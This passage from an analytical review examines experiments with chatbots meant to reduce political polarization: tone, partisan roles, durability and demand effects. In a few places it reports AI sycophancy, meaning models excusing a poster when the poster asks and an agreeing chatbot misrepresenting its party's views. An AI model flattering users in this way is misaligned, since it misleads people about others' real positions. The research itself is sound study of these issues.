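An Ideological Turing Test goes further than playing devil's advocate. It adapts Alan Turing's test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human. In the ideological version, judges try to tell people who hold a view from people who are pretending to hold it. To pass, a pretender has to argue for the view as its supporters would, without caricaturing it.

Brand and colleagues used the test to measure how well people know the other side's reasons. Gamba and colleagues turned it into an exercise in which students debated or wrote alone. The researchers rewarded sincerity as well as good arguments, to discourage students from aiming only for clever rhetoric.

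The two students in each debate secretly held the same opinion, but one defended it while the other pretended to oppose it. Students who warmed to their opponents were therefore responding to someone who agreed with them. This makes the exercise more like arguing with a chatbot than it first appears, since a chatbot's position is also assigned.

Students who wrote in favor of the opposing side seemed to warm to it more at first than students who debated for it, but only the debaters' warmth was still detectable at the follow-up. Gamba and colleagues conclude that having to defend the opposing view against someone else makes the warmth last.

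That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. Only 13 students who had written for the opposite side completed the follow-up, and the difference in warmth between them and the debaters was not statistically significant. Debaters who argued for the opposite side did not warm significantly more than those who defended their own, either immediately or later. The opinions of those who argued for the opposite side moved significantly further at first, but the difference was no longer significant by the follow-up. So the experiment can't establish which side students should argue in live debates to reduce hostility.

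Telling people to pass as an opponent might be counterproductive, because *Perspective Taking and Self-Persuasion* found that imagining oneself as an opponent weakens self-persuasion. Students who took the opposing side still changed their opinions, perhaps because 25 minutes of preparation gave them time to find arguments that fitted their own values. They might have changed them more if they had only had to make the best case they could, but the experiment couldn't test this because every student had to try to seem sincere.

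Gamba and colleagues' results resemble Zhu and colleagues' in one respect. In both experiments, people who argued against their own view seemed to gain more at first from writing alone, while a partner seemed to help more later. Two independent experiments with similar results are somewhat more convincing than one. However, Gamba and colleagues measured warmth toward opponents, whereas Zhu and colleagues found their delayed effect in trait empathy, and both comparisons depend on the few writers who came back.

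A chatbot may or may not be able to replace the student opponent. Gamba and colleagues found that how much one student changed was unrelated to how much their partner changed. They take this to mean that the particular partner matters little and that a language model could play the part. But they had only 35 complete pairs at the follow-up, enough to rule out only large effects, and all the partners were students at the same university. A language model also differs from a student because it never runs out of arguments. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, people who argued against their own view had less empathy afterward if their opponent was a language model than if they wrote alone. To find out whether the chatbot caused this difference, researchers would need to randomly assign people to argue the opposing side against a person, against a chatbot or on their own, and question them again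 a few weeks later.

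## How should the AI speak, and whose side should it take?

Whichever side participants argue, a designer has to decide how the chatbot talks and whom it claims to speak for. A blunt chatbot seems to moderate people's positions as much as a polite one, but it leaves them with a worse opinion of their opponents. The experiments on whom the chatbot speaks for are harder to interpret. People warmed most to the other party when a chatbot speaking for that party agreed with them, but a chatbot that agrees with people gives them no opposing argument to consider.

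### The same argument in two tones

Conversational receptiveness consists of a few habits of wording, which *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) lists as hedging one's claims, emphasizing points of agreement, acknowledging the other person's perspective and putting things in positive terms. Active listening adds signs of interest without judgement. A listener can nod, paraphrase and ask questions face to face, but has to rely mostly on questions in a typed chat.

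Suppose the woman in the voting-by-mail example writes that nurses on long shifts can't always get to a polling place. A blunt chatbot might reply: "That doesn't justify giving up the secret ballot. At home, a husband can stand over his wife while she votes, and nobody will ever know. Longer opening hours would solve your problem."

A receptive chatbot could make the same case like this: "I see why this matters to you, and I agree that a nurse on a long shift should be able to vote. I still think voting at home may be risky. A husband could look over his wife's shoulder, and it might be hard for anyone to find out. Longer opening hours might help nurses without that risk." It could show active listening by adding, "What would worry you about relying on longer hours?"

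Both replies are invented. They contain the same objection and the same alternative, so any difference in their effects would come from the wording.

### Tone and positions

In *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel compared these styles in two experiments in early 2025. The first included 508 Democrats and Republicans, and the second included 527 people recruited to match the US population in age, gender, race and ethnicity.

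Participants marked their positions on gun regulation, the budget deficit, energy policy and US involvement in the war in Ukraine. The researchers then asked each person to write at least three sentences about the issue on which they had given their most extreme answer, without telling them why that issue was chosen. These sentences opened the chat. Participants then had to send at least six messages to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that is now outdated. They knew they were talking to an AI.

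One chatbot argued bluntly against the person's position. Another argued receptively and ended each message with active listening. A third, included only in the first experiment, used receptive wording without active listening. A control chatbot chatted pleasantly about people's experiences with firefighters.

The table shows the differences between the groups, measured in standard deviations (d). A positive number means people moderated more, or came to feel better about their opponents, with the chatbot named first. The figures marked "about" are approximate because they come from subtracting one published difference from another.

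| Comparison | Position | Feeling thermometer | Character ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receptive and listening, against firefighters | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Blunt, against firefighters | 0.28 | about −0.32 | about 0 |
| Receptive and listening, against blunt | No clear difference | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Receptive only, against firefighters (first experiment) | No clear difference | −0.01 | 0.21 (not significant) |
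| Receptive only, against blunt (first experiment) | No clear difference | 0.55 | 0.33 |

The blunt chatbot and the receptive one each moved people about 0.3 points further toward the middle than the firefighter chat did, on a scale where 0 is the midpoint and 5 the most extreme position. This result depends on combining the experiments, because the groups in the first experiment did not differ significantly.

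The average participant moved about 0.6 points toward the middle, but the counterarguments can explain only roughly half of that. People who talked about firefighters must have moderated too, as people with extreme views often do when they answer again. Without the firefighter group for comparison, the chatbots would have looked a little more than twice as effective as they were.

### Tone and feelings

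Hruschka and Appel measured feelings toward "a person who would disagree" on the issue, which is closer to the aim of an open-mindedness exercise than feelings toward a party. Participants rated such a person on a feeling thermometer and rated how selfish, hypocritical, mean, open-minded, intelligent and empathetic the person would be.

On both measures, people thought better of their opponents after talking with the receptive, listening chatbot than after the blunt one. Those who used the receptive chatbot also felt warmer toward their opponents than people who had talked about firefighters, so a pleasant chat alone doesn't explain the result. These effect sizes look larger because they are based on the spread of people's changes rather than the spread of their ratings.

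The receptive, listening chatbot also raised people's intellectual humility about the issue under discussion (d = 0.26), measured with statements about, for example, being open to new information that might change one's view. Humbler people moderated their positions slightly more (a correlation of 0.18), and Hruschka and Appel conclude that humility accounts for part of the moderation. If so, that part was small, because the blunt chatbot moderated positions just as much.

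Argyle and colleagues also found that people can moderate their positions without becoming more respectful toward opponents. Designers have a practical reason to measure both positions and respect, since a team that looked only at positions would have rated the blunt chatbot as highly as the receptive one.

### Did the blunt chatbot make people colder?

Hruschka and Appel warn that an unreceptive chatbot "could fuel polarization", and their results partly support this. On the feeling thermometer, people who talked to the receptive chatbot ended up 0.23 standard deviations warmer than those who chatted about firefighters, and 0.55 warmer than those who talked to the blunt chatbot. The blunt chatbot therefore left people about 0.32 standard deviations colder than the firefighter chat did, a difference unlikely to be due to chance with over a thousand participants. The character ratings, however,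 show no such harm.

Most of the harm seems to come from the first experiment, in which all the participants were partisans. The blunt chatbot left them about 0.56 standard deviations colder than the firefighter chat did. The combined figure implies a difference of only about 0.15 in the second experiment, which is small enough to be chance. Partisans may react more strongly to bluntness, but timing could also explain the gap, because the experiments took place three weeks apart while news about Ukraine was changing quickly.

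"Colder" here means colder than the firefighter group. Across all groups, the average rating of opponents rose by about two degrees during the session, so people who met the blunt chatbot may have cooled or may only have missed the rise. Either way, an organizer would have gotten warmer ratings of opponents by having them talk about firefighters instead.

Not every combative chatbot does this. Among people who defended their own view, Zhu and colleagues' debating chatbot did no worse than the one that discussed the issue with them. The debating chatbot softened its rebuttals, whereas Hruschka and Appel told theirs to avoid receptive phrases. A chatbot can probably argue hard as long as it acknowledges the person it is arguing with.

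### The wording or the questions?

Receptive wording without active listening did not improve feelings toward opponents compared with the firefighter chat, but it did clearly better than bluntness. This might mean that receptive wording only prevents harm and that questions produce the warmth.

The experiments can't establish whether the chatbot's questions matter. Hruschka and Appel left the receptive-only chatbot out of the second experiment because they had seen no difference between it and the listening version in the first. The listening version therefore had two chances to show an advantage over the firefighter chat, while the receptive-only version had one. Testing whether the questions matter would require comparing the two versions directly, with several hundred people in each group.

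Participants also adopted the chatbot's manner. Those who talked with the receptive, listening chatbot wrote more receptive messages in the conversation than those who talked with the blunt one (d = 0.61). This did not carry over when they replied to another participant's opinion on a different topic. So people seem to have been responding in kind, which is useful during an exercise, rather than learning a skill.

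### Receptive without giving in

A chatbot that acknowledges everything a person says can end up agreeing with them. Isley and colleagues argue that receptiveness and agreement are separate. Someone can tell a friend that they understand why she loves a poem and still call it flawed, or they can praise it insincerely to flatter her.

AI models don't always keep the two apart. Isley and colleagues gave models personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The models judged each conflict twice, once from the poster's own account and once from a neutral third-person account. A score of 0.5 means that, on balance, a model blamed the poster equally in both cases, and a higher score means that it went easier on the poster when the poster was asking.

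When the researchers told Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash to be more receptive, Claude's score rose from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini's from 0.49 to 0.54. The researchers then had both models write an ordinary answer and reword it without changing its judgement. The replies became much more receptive, but the scores stayed close to neutral (0.48 and 0.50).

In an open-mindedness exercise, the chatbot could follow the same two steps, writing its objection and then softening the wording. Isley and colleagues tested moral advice, where the model has to form its own judgement. In an exercise, the designer assigns the chatbot's position, so it might not change sides as readily, but it could still concede points that a real opponent would contest.

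Sycophancy is hard to test for because some common tests count acknowledgement and a positive tone as symptoms. When Isley and colleagues had a model rewrite human comments to be more receptive, the tests scored the new versions as more sycophantic, even though 98% of them kept the original verdict. A designer who relied on such a test might reject the kind of opponent that Hruschka and Appel found most effective. Checking whether the chatbot's position shifts during the conversation would be more informative.

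Making current models more polite may also help little. In an experiment with 200 people, Isley and colleagues found that rewriting human comments to be more receptive raised their rated quality by 1.5 points on a seven-point scale. Rewriting model-written replies the same way raised their rating by only 0.13 points, probably because they were already fairly receptive.

### Giving the chatbot a party

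Hruschka and Appel's chatbot spoke only as an AI. A designer could also present the chatbot as a supporter of a party, but would then have to decide which party it should support and whether it should agree with the participant.

In ordinary life, these two things usually go together. A Democrat who talks politics with a Republican expects disagreement, so it is hard to tell whether the party or the disagreement affects how they feel afterwards. Kim and colleagues separated the two by giving GPT-4.1 one of four roles:

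- a supporter of the participant's own party who agreed with the participant
- a supporter of the participant's own party who disagreed
- a supporter of the other party who agreed
- a supporter of the other party who disagreed.

The experiment, run in September 2025, involved 1,983 Democrats and Republicans. In its first message, the chatbot stated which party's viewpoint it was giving and whether it agreed. Participants could reply up to four times. The economy was the most popular topic, and others included gun policy and abortion.

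The table compares each role with the agreeing co-partisan, in points out of 100. Kim and colleagues chose this baseline because people mostly discuss politics with allies who share their views.

| Chatbot's role | Warmth toward own party | Warmth toward other party | Affective polarization | Perceived issue polarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing out-partisan | −1.0 | +4.3 | −5.3 | −9.6 |
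| Disagreeing co-partisan | −2.3 | +0.9 (not significant) | −3.1 | −4.6 |
| Disagreeing out-partisan | −0.7 (not significant) | +2.3 | −3.0 | No clear change |

Participants started with an average gap of 47.5 degrees between their ratings of the two parties. The agreeing out-partisan reduced it by 11%, and the disagreeing co-partisan by about 7%. Most of the effects had disappeared by a follow-up at least a month later.

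None of the roles Kim and colleagues tested clearly changed how extreme people's own positions were. This differs from Hruschka and Appel's result and from most of the persuasion experiments, but Kim and colleagues were not trying to persuade anyone. They told the chatbot to be brief and instructed the disagreeing versions to correct mistaken beliefs about the parties. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people talked with a chatbot before a discussion with other people, and their opinions shifted more after an opposing chatbot than after either of the other two types.

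The experiment had no group that skipped the chat or discussed something else. An agreeing co-partisan may have made people fonder of their own party. If so, part of the 5.3-point difference would come from that role increasing polarization rather than the other roles reducing it.

### Surprise, or a liking for agreement?

Kim and colleagues explain their results by expectation violation. People usually judge a political opponent by category. A listener who hears a Republican say what they expect from Republicans learns nothing new. An opponent who unexpectedly agrees doesn't fit the category, so the listener has to think about the individual and may revise their view of the group. A member of the listener's own party who unexpectedly disagrees can have a similar effect, by showing that the party is less uniform than the listener assumed.

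To test this, the researchers compared the two surprising roles with the two predictable ones, a comparison they had not preregistered. The surprising roles reduced affective polarization by 2.7 points more and perceived issue polarization by 6.7 points more.

People may like a party more when someone speaking for it agrees with them, and this simpler explanation fits their feelings toward the parties about equally well. Agreeing with people rather than disagreeing made them 2.3 degrees warmer toward their own party when the chatbot was a co-partisan, and 2.0 degrees warmer toward the other party when it was an out-partisan. These effects are nearly the same size, even though only agreement from an out-partisan is surprising.

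Penn Engineering's *To Reduce Political Polarization, Start by Looking Beyond Politics* describes a similar reaction between humans. People felt closer to a stranger after reading an essay in which the stranger agreed with them and less close after one in which the stranger disagreed, and the drop was much larger than the rise.

To separate the effect of surprise from that of agreement, researchers would need an opponent who disagrees but is surprising in another way, such as by being unusually fair. Kim and colleagues suggest such experiments. Their disagreeing out-partisan already comes close to such an opponent, because it was civil and was instructed to look beyond stereotypes. It made people warmer toward the other party.

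Kim and colleagues treat that result with caution. When they looked only at people who had recognized the chatbot's position, the out-partisan chatbot that disagreed with them no longer had a significant effect. But this check removed the 37% who did not say that the chatbot mostly disagreed with them. These people may be the ones who had found common ground with it, and leaving them out also undoes the random assignment, so the original result deserves more weight than the check suggests.

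Politeness made the disagreeing co-partisan's objections even harder to notice. Only 54% of the people who talked with it said that it had mostly disagreed with them. This is the risk of receptive wording, since people can't learn from an objection they haven't noticed.

### Differences between Democrats and Republicans

The disagreeing co-partisan worked mainly on Democrats. It reduced their affective polarization by 5.1 points, compared with a statistically insignificant 1.0 points among Republicans. The difference between the parties is statistically significant (p is about 0.02, based on the published standard errors), but it is one of many comparisons that Kim and colleagues explored, so it needs to be replicated.

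The agreeing out-partisan chatbot reduced affective polarization by 6.7 points among Democrats and 3.7 among Republicans, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers write that only this role had a significant effect on Republicans, but their detailed results also show that the disagreeing out-partisan reduced polarization among Republicans by 3.2 points, slightly more than among Democrats. Republicans therefore seem to respond to chatbots that represent the other side, whether or not the chatbots agree with them.

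Kim and colleagues suggest that Republicans may be more committed to their party or more skeptical of an AI that contradicts their expectations. Or Democrats may have had more to learn. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* found that Democrats greatly underestimated how much Republicans care about buying environmentally friendly products, while Republicans were only slightly wrong about Democrats. After talking with a chatbot that represented the other party, Democrats also warmed more than Republicans did (d = 0.46 vs. 0.29). This could help explain why the agreeing out-partisan did somewhat better with Democrats, but not why a disagreeing co-partisan affected them more.

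### When people cool toward their own side

The disagreeing co-partisan narrowed the gap between people's ratings of the two parties mostly by lowering their ratings of their own party.

If the aim is to make people less hostile toward opponents, lowering their opinion of their own party is a failure, even though it improves the score. Someone who thinks a little less of their own party and just as badly of the other is no more willing to listen to a neighbor who votes differently. In the extreme case, a chatbot could eliminate the gap between people's ratings of the two parties by making them despise both.

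Feeling cooler toward one's own side may have some benefits, though. Participants had rated their own party at 74 degrees, so they still felt warmly toward it after a two-degree drop. They also came to see their party's position on the issue as 5.4 points further from their own. If they had overestimated how much their allies agreed with them, this change made their view more accurate. People who know that their allies disagree among themselves might also be less afraid to voice doubts, although Kim and colleagues did not ask about this.

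The disagreeing co-partisan also has an advantage in presenting opposing arguments, because people can't dismiss it as the enemy. On topics other than the economy, people who talked with it ended up with positions 2.8 points less extreme. No other role had a significant moderating effect on those topics. This result was also exploratory, and the earlier experiment with 3,231 people in the UK and the US found that the party a counterargument came from made no significant difference.

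Reporting people's ratings of their opponents and of their own side separately would avoid most of the confusion. An organizer could then count warmth toward opponents as the main result and treat a cooler view of one's own side as a side effect. Whether that side effect is welcome would depend on what people believed beforehand.

### A fair likeness of the other side

The agreeing out-partisan had the best results on feelings, but it is an odd choice for an open-mindedness exercise because it gives no reasons against the person's view. People who discussed the economy with it ended up 3.6 points more extreme in their positions than those who talked with an agreeing co-partisan, perhaps because praise from an opponent is more convincing than praise from an ally.

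It may also mislead, because the chatbot claimed to speak for many members of the other party while agreeing with whatever the participant had written. Many Republicans probably share a Democrat's worry about grocery prices, but far fewer share the typical Democrat's position on abortion, and the chatbot would have agreed with either. Participants seem to have noticed, because on average they rated how accurately it represented its party below the midpoint of the scale.

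After this conversation, people thought the parties were 9.6 points closer together on the issue. Kim and colleagues cite evidence that people tend to exaggerate such distances, so the conversation may have made their estimates more accurate. The researchers can't confirm this, because each participant rated a statement based on their own words, and no poll has measured what Democrats and Republicans think of those statements.

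*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* offers a more honest approach. The researchers gave 500 Democrats and Republicans ten minutes with GPT-4o to find out how the other party thinks about environmental policy. They asked GPT-4o to answer as a typical member of that party, without telling it which positions to take. They could check the result because they had asked participants from both parties the same six questions about environmentally friendly consumption, on a scale from 1 to 5.

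The chatbots exaggerated the difference between the parties. Real Republicans averaged 3.7 and the Republican chatbot 3.1, while real Democrats averaged 4.1 and the Democratic chatbot 4.6. Even so, people's guesses about the other party became 0.39 points more accurate on average, and their ratings of it rose by 4.3 degrees.

The researchers' explanation is that a guide only has to be less wrong than the person it is guiding. This explanation fits Democrats well, since their guesses about Republicans were about 1.5 standard deviations too low, while the chatbot's were only 0.6 too low. It fits Republicans less well, since their average guess about Democrats was closer to the truth than the chatbot's. Their guesses still improved slightly, possibly because an accurate average can hide large individual errors in both directions. This part of the research had no control group, so some of the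 improvement may have come from answering the questions a second time.

Another experiment, with 679 Democrats, did have control groups. Democrats who questioned a Republican chatbot then rated Republicans at 29 degrees, compared with 17 among those who debated cats versus dogs with a chatbot or played a video game. The chatbot did not have to agree with participants to raise their ratings of Republicans.

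The content of the political chatbots' answers about Republicans may have mattered more than their tone. The researchers had another model score all the conversations, and the largest difference between the political chatbots and the cats-and-dogs ones was how much they contradicted stereotypes. In the experiment with the 679 Democrats, the cats-and-dogs chatbot came across as more empathic than the political one. This doesn't contradict Hruschka and Appel, because all of these chatbots were polite and the participants were asking questions, not defending a position.

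A typical opponent therefore looks like a better choice than an agreeable one, provided the chatbot portrays typical opponents accurately. The researchers expect chatbots to do better if designers match them to real survey data. In the voting-by-mail example, the chatbot could check what share of opponents accept early voting or longer opening hours, concede those points, and argue only for what most opponents believe. It would still disagree with the woman, but perhaps about less than she expected.

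## Do the effects last, and do they reach beyond the conversation?

Most of the effects described so far come from questionnaires answered minutes after a conversation. An exercise is worth more if people are still more open a month later, or if they treat a real opponent differently. In the few studies that have checked, changes of position sometimes lasted a month, but warmer feelings toward the other party mostly faded. There is little evidence that people behave differently once the chat is over.

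### What remained weeks later

One of the longest follow-ups is in a University of Waterloo master's thesis, *Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025). Sheen had GPT-3.5 argue to Americans that people should be free to buy and sell kidneys. The chatbot appealed to the overall benefits, moral duty or emotion, or told a story. A control group wrote a paragraph about their own view instead. All 632 participants rated the idea on a nine-point scale before and after the task, and many rated it again one, seven and 18 weeks later.

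The table sets this beside the other follow-ups of AI conversations.

| Study | Outcome | Delay | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walter, first experiment | Position on aid to Ukraine | About 29 days | A significant shift toward the midpoint |
| *Beyond argumentation* | Positions on contested policies | One month | Mixed results |
| Sheen | Opinion of legal kidney sales | 1, 7 and 18 weeks | A significant difference from the control group at one week only |
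| Kim and colleagues | Warmth toward each party | At least four weeks | No significant effect |
| Kim and colleagues | Perceived distance from one's own party on the issue | At least four weeks | 3.9 of the original 5.4 points, after talking with a disagreeing co-partisan |
| Zhu and colleagues | Gap in feelings between those who agree and disagree | 14 days | Nothing, though the second session had a new topic |
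| *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* | Confidence in one's position | Up to 21 days | Confidence still lower |
| Costello and colleagues | Belief in a conspiracy theory | Two months | Belief still lower |

Walter's follow-up is good evidence that a short chat can shift a political position for a month. Only 70% of participants returned, which would be a problem if the chatbot had mainly persuaded the people who came back. Walter therefore recalculated the immediate effect for only those people and found it was almost the same as in the full sample. The people who didn't return may still have drifted back to their old positions.

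Sheen's thesis concludes that only the stories still worked after seven weeks, but it bases this on comparing each group with its own starting point. The group that heard a story had changed significantly (p = 0.045) and the group that heard about overall benefits had not (p = 0.08), although the two changes were nearly the same size. A direct test showed no sign that the groups had changed by different amounts. At 18 weeks, the effect was about the same for arguments about overall benefits (d = 0.25) as for stories (d = 0.24). Designers therefore have no good reason to prefer a chatbot that tells stories.

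With the four kinds of argument combined, the chatbot's advantage over the control group was 0.42 standard deviations right after the conversation, 0.26 after one week, 0.14 after seven weeks and 0.13 after 18 weeks. The last two figures are not statistically significant, but only about 85 people remained in the control group by the end, too few to detect an effect that small. The people who had talked with the chatbot were still 0.32 points more favorable than at the start, while the control group had hardly changed.

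Sheen expected the effects of conversation to last because it makes people think harder than reading does. The experiment can't confirm this because nobody read the same arguments as a text. In a second experiment, people who said they remembered the conversation vividly had changed their opinions more, but remembering the arguments accurately made no difference. The effects of a vivid conversation may last longer, or people may remember a conversation more vividly if it persuaded them.

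*AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, an article from the US think tank AEI, also describes the effects of recent persuasion trials as durable. In one trial, about six minutes with a chatbot that favored Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. That chatbot was campaigning for a candidate, so the trial is better evidence about how long persuasion lasts than about open-mindedness.

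### Do positions outlast feelings?

In the table, people appear to keep a new position longer than they keep warmer feelings, but none of the studies tested this properly. Walter's persuading chatbot had not made people feel warmer, so there was no warmth to lose, and Kim and colleagues' chatbots had not clearly changed anyone's position. A fair test needs a conversation that changes both and a follow-up that measures both. Hruschka and Appel's receptive chatbot changed both, but their study had no follow-up.

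The studies also differ in design. Walter compared persuasion with validation on a single issue and asked about a policy. Kim and colleagues used an agreeing co-partisan as their baseline, let people choose the issue, and asked about whole parties. People see news about the parties nearly every day, and much of it could undo the effect of one pleasant conversation.

Kim and colleagues' detailed results allow feelings and beliefs to be compared within one study. Right after the conversation, the agreeing out-partisan had made people 4.3 degrees warmer toward the other party and had made its position on the issue seem 11.3 points closer to their own. At least four weeks later, the extra warmth had fallen to 0.5 degrees, but the other party's position still seemed 4.6 points closer. The 4.6-point effect is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Still, together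 with the lasting change in how people saw their own party, it suggests that people may remember what they learned about others' positions even after the warmth has faded.

"No significant effect" also covers two situations. For the agreeing out-partisan, the published standard error implies that the remaining warmth was probably no more than about 2 degrees, so at least half of the original effect had gone. For the disagreeing out-partisan, the effect was 2.3 degrees at first and 1.7 at the follow-up. The plausible range for the follow-up runs from slightly below zero to about 3.6, so the warmth might have vanished or lasted in full. This second result matters more here because the partner in an open-mindedness exercise is closer to a disagreeing out-partisan than to an agreeing one.

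Experiments with human partners don't settle whether the effects last, either. The warmth from Santoro and Broockman's video calls had disappeared after three months, but the students who debated for the opposing side in Gamba and colleagues' experiment still felt warmer a few weeks later.

### Answering to please the researcher

Some measured effects may fade because participants' views never really changed. People in a study sometimes give the answer they think the researchers want, which psychologists call a demand effect. The woman in the voting-by-mail example rated her opponents' reasons 2 before the chat and 4 afterwards. She may think better of those reasons now, or she may have noticed being asked the same question before and after a polite argument and guessed that the researchers hoped for a higher number.

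A disguised follow-up reduces this problem. Walter invited people back under a different researcher's account name, changed the survey's layout and colors, and added unrelated questions. People who don't connect the two surveys have no reason to repeat an answer they gave to please the first researcher. Some participants may still have made the connection, since Walter asked the same question about Ukraine both times. Kim and colleagues also presented their follow-up as an unrelated study.

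If an effect persists in a disguised follow-up, it is unlikely that participants were just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. If the effect has disappeared, either a real change wore off or participants had only been polite. Kim and colleagues accept that their results fit both explanations and treat their immediate effects as an upper limit on any lasting change.

Researchers can also make their aims harder to guess during the first session, as Zhu and colleagues did with their cover story about training AI. Kim and colleagues gave everyone the same task, a political chat with a partisan bot, so participants would have had to guess which kind of bot the researchers expected to work. They also cite research in which results hardly changed when participants learned an experiment's purpose.

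Walter argues that demand effects are usually too small to explain the result on Ukraine, since they averaged about 0.13 standard deviations in earlier research and the effect in this experiment was 0.42. But that average may not apply here, because a chatbot that spends six minutes recommending a particular answer gives its users a strong hint about what to say. Walter argues more convincingly that it isn't obvious which answer would please the researcher, since people might think it looks good either to change their minds or to stand firm.

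Hruschka and Appel's results are also hard to explain solely by participants' desire to please the researchers. Participants could have tried to sound tolerant after talking with either chatbot, but those who talked with the blunt one reported colder feelings toward opponents than those who talked with the receptive one.

### Other issues

If an exercise makes someone more open-minded in general, the benefit should extend beyond the issue they discussed, but so far it mostly hasn't. Zhu and colleagues found no change in people's positions on three issues that had not come up in the chat, even among those who had changed their position on the issue they discussed. In *Beyond argumentation*, Enríquez found minimal effects on other issues.

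This is less discouraging than it sounds, because a good argument about the secret ballot gives nobody a reason to change their mind about oil drilling. People could also become more willing to listen to arguments about drilling without changing their position, and a question about their position would not measure that.

Zhu and colleagues' second session is a rough test of whether people felt better about opponents on other issues. People who had defended their own view in the first session came back two weeks later and rated those who agreed and disagreed with them on a new topic. The gap between the two ratings was no longer smaller than at the start. The improvement may have faded, or it may have applied only to opponents on the first topic. Asking about both topics would have helped separate these explanations.

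### Meeting a real opponent

The purpose of practicing with a chatbot is arguably to do better with people. Hruschka and Appel found that participants were more willing to talk with a human opponent after talking with the receptive chatbot than after talking with the blunt one (d = 0.29). But the receptive wording participants picked up from the chatbot did not carry over into a reply to another person.

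Receptive wording does seem to spread between people. In the experiments in *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict*, training one person to use it led their political opponent to use it more too. A single use also improved how people judged each other and each other's group. The contrast with Hruschka and Appel's result may be smaller than it seems, because their participants had to start a new exchange on a new subject. People may need deliberate practice, as the trained participants had, to use the wording with an opponent who isn't already using it.

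*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* reports a study in which 83 participants, recruited among students, discussed whether economic growth helps to protect the environment with a GPT-3.5 chatbot that always agreed with them, always disagreed or gave both sides. Immediately afterwards, they spent about ten minutes typing to a human research assistant who disagreed with them and slowly worked toward a consensus. The research assistant used a script, so everyone faced much the same opponent.

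Participants expressed agreement in 49% of their exchanges with the human after talking to the agreeing chatbot, 39% after the balanced one and 31% after the disagreeing one. Open disagreement was rare in all three groups, at 11% to 14%, so the disagreeing chatbot did not make people more combative. People who had talked to it were more likely to give mixed or noncommittal replies.

It isn't clear that the agreeing chatbot prepared people better. It told them "I completely agree with you", and they may simply have picked up the phrase. People who had talked to the disagreeing chatbot tended to praise the human's reasoning, while those who had talked to the agreeing one more often mentioned friendliness. Praise for reasoning might count as a success for an exercise meant to help people weigh arguments, even if they exchange fewer pleasantries.

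Everyone in the experiment talked to a chatbot before the discussion, so it can't show whether any of the chatbots was better than none. The researchers also analyzed 502 exchanges as if they were independent, although each person contributed about six. This makes the differences look more certain than they are. The topic was fairly abstract, and the researchers caution that the results may not apply to issues tied to people's political identity.

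### What people do with their money

Answering a questionnaire takes little effort, so a few researchers have also watched what people do. After the conversations about immigration, Walter gave each participant a dollar and let them share it with someone who held the opposite view. Economists call this a dictator game, because the recipient has no say. On average, participants gave away 20 to 25 cents, whether they had talked with the AI, talked with a human or read the list of arguments.

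The three didn't differ in their effect on generosity. Walter concludes that none of them had an effect, but everyone went through one of them before playing the game, so all three might have made people more generous by the same amount. Walter had also planned a second game to test cooperation, but a programming error made its results unusable.

In the experiment on Ukraine, participants could follow a link to contact their representative in Congress and copy a ready-made message. Slightly more people in the persuasion group chose the moderate message, but so few used the link that the difference could easily be due to chance.

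Enríquez did find a change in behavior. Socratic dialogue led people with extreme positions to donate more to causes associated with the other party. That experiment had a suitable comparison group, which may be why it found an effect. Another possible reason is that giving to a cause is different from giving to a stranger. Someone whose position on abortion has softened has a new reason to support a moderate charity, but no particular reason to give an opponent 30 cents rather than 20.

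### Warmth and democratic commitments

Many people worry about polarization because they fear that partisans who hate each other will stop following democratic rules. Conversations have done little about this so far. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, no version of the chatbot changed people's support for political violence or for undemocratic practices by their own party. Santoro and Broockman's video calls warmed people to the other side but didn't improve any of the democratic outcomes measured in the study.

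Zhu and colleagues found a possible harm. Among people who defended their own view, those who argued with the chatbot ended up with lower support for democratic norms, relative to their starting level, than those who wrote an essay (d = 0.35, p = 0.024).

A ceiling effect makes this result hard to interpret. Before the session, 44% of participants had already given the highest possible score for support for democratic norms. Their scores could fall but not rise, so the scale detects harm more easily than improvement. Kim and colleagues had a similar problem, a floor effect, because hardly anyone supported violence to begin with.

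The ceiling alone can't explain why the chatbot group did worse, since random assignment should have put about as many people at the top of the scale in the essay group. But the ceiling could have exaggerated the difference. If arguing with a chatbot made people reconsider their answers more, in both directions, the scale would have recorded most of the falls and missed many of the rises. The comparison also uses only some of the 58 essay writers, and Zhu and colleagues treated the question as exploratory. The result justifies continuing to measure democratic norms, but it isn't strong evidence that the exercise damages them.

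Warmer feelings toward opponents don't necessarily make people more committed to democracy. Support for democratic rules is tested when following them means losing. A man may like his neighbor and still want his party to close the polling station on their street because the neighbor votes for the other party. People can also detest their opponents and still defend their opponents' right to vote. An exercise meant to strengthen democratic commitments would probably have to address them directly, for example by having participants discuss what each side should do after losing an election.

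### Does a second session help?

Kim and colleagues expect that lasting change may require repeated conversations, but they tested only one.

The benefits did not clearly build up over the two sessions in Zhu and colleagues' study, and trait empathy did not increase further in the second. Political intolerance, the unwillingness to grant political rights to groups one dislikes, fell during the first session whichever side people argued for, but had returned to its original level by the start of the second.

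The exception was support for democratic norms among people who argued against their own view. It was slightly higher at the end of the second session than at the start of the first (d = 0.19, p = 0.014), despite the ceiling. This result has the same weaknesses as the delayed rise in trait empathy, namely many unadjusted tests and too few returning essay writers. Only 350 of the 527 participants completed both sessions, and women and Republicans were more likely to drop out.

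Velez and colleagues' eight weeks of hidden persuasion had almost no effect, but that is weak evidence that repetition doesn't help, because the subject rarely came up and nobody in that group had a series of deliberate arguments. Two sessions on different topics are also a limited test, because people couldn't use the second to return to an argument they had been thinking about. To find out whether practice helps, researchers could randomly assign people to one session or six, repeat some topics, and test how they handle a disagreement with a human a few months later.

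## Would people take part if they were not paid?

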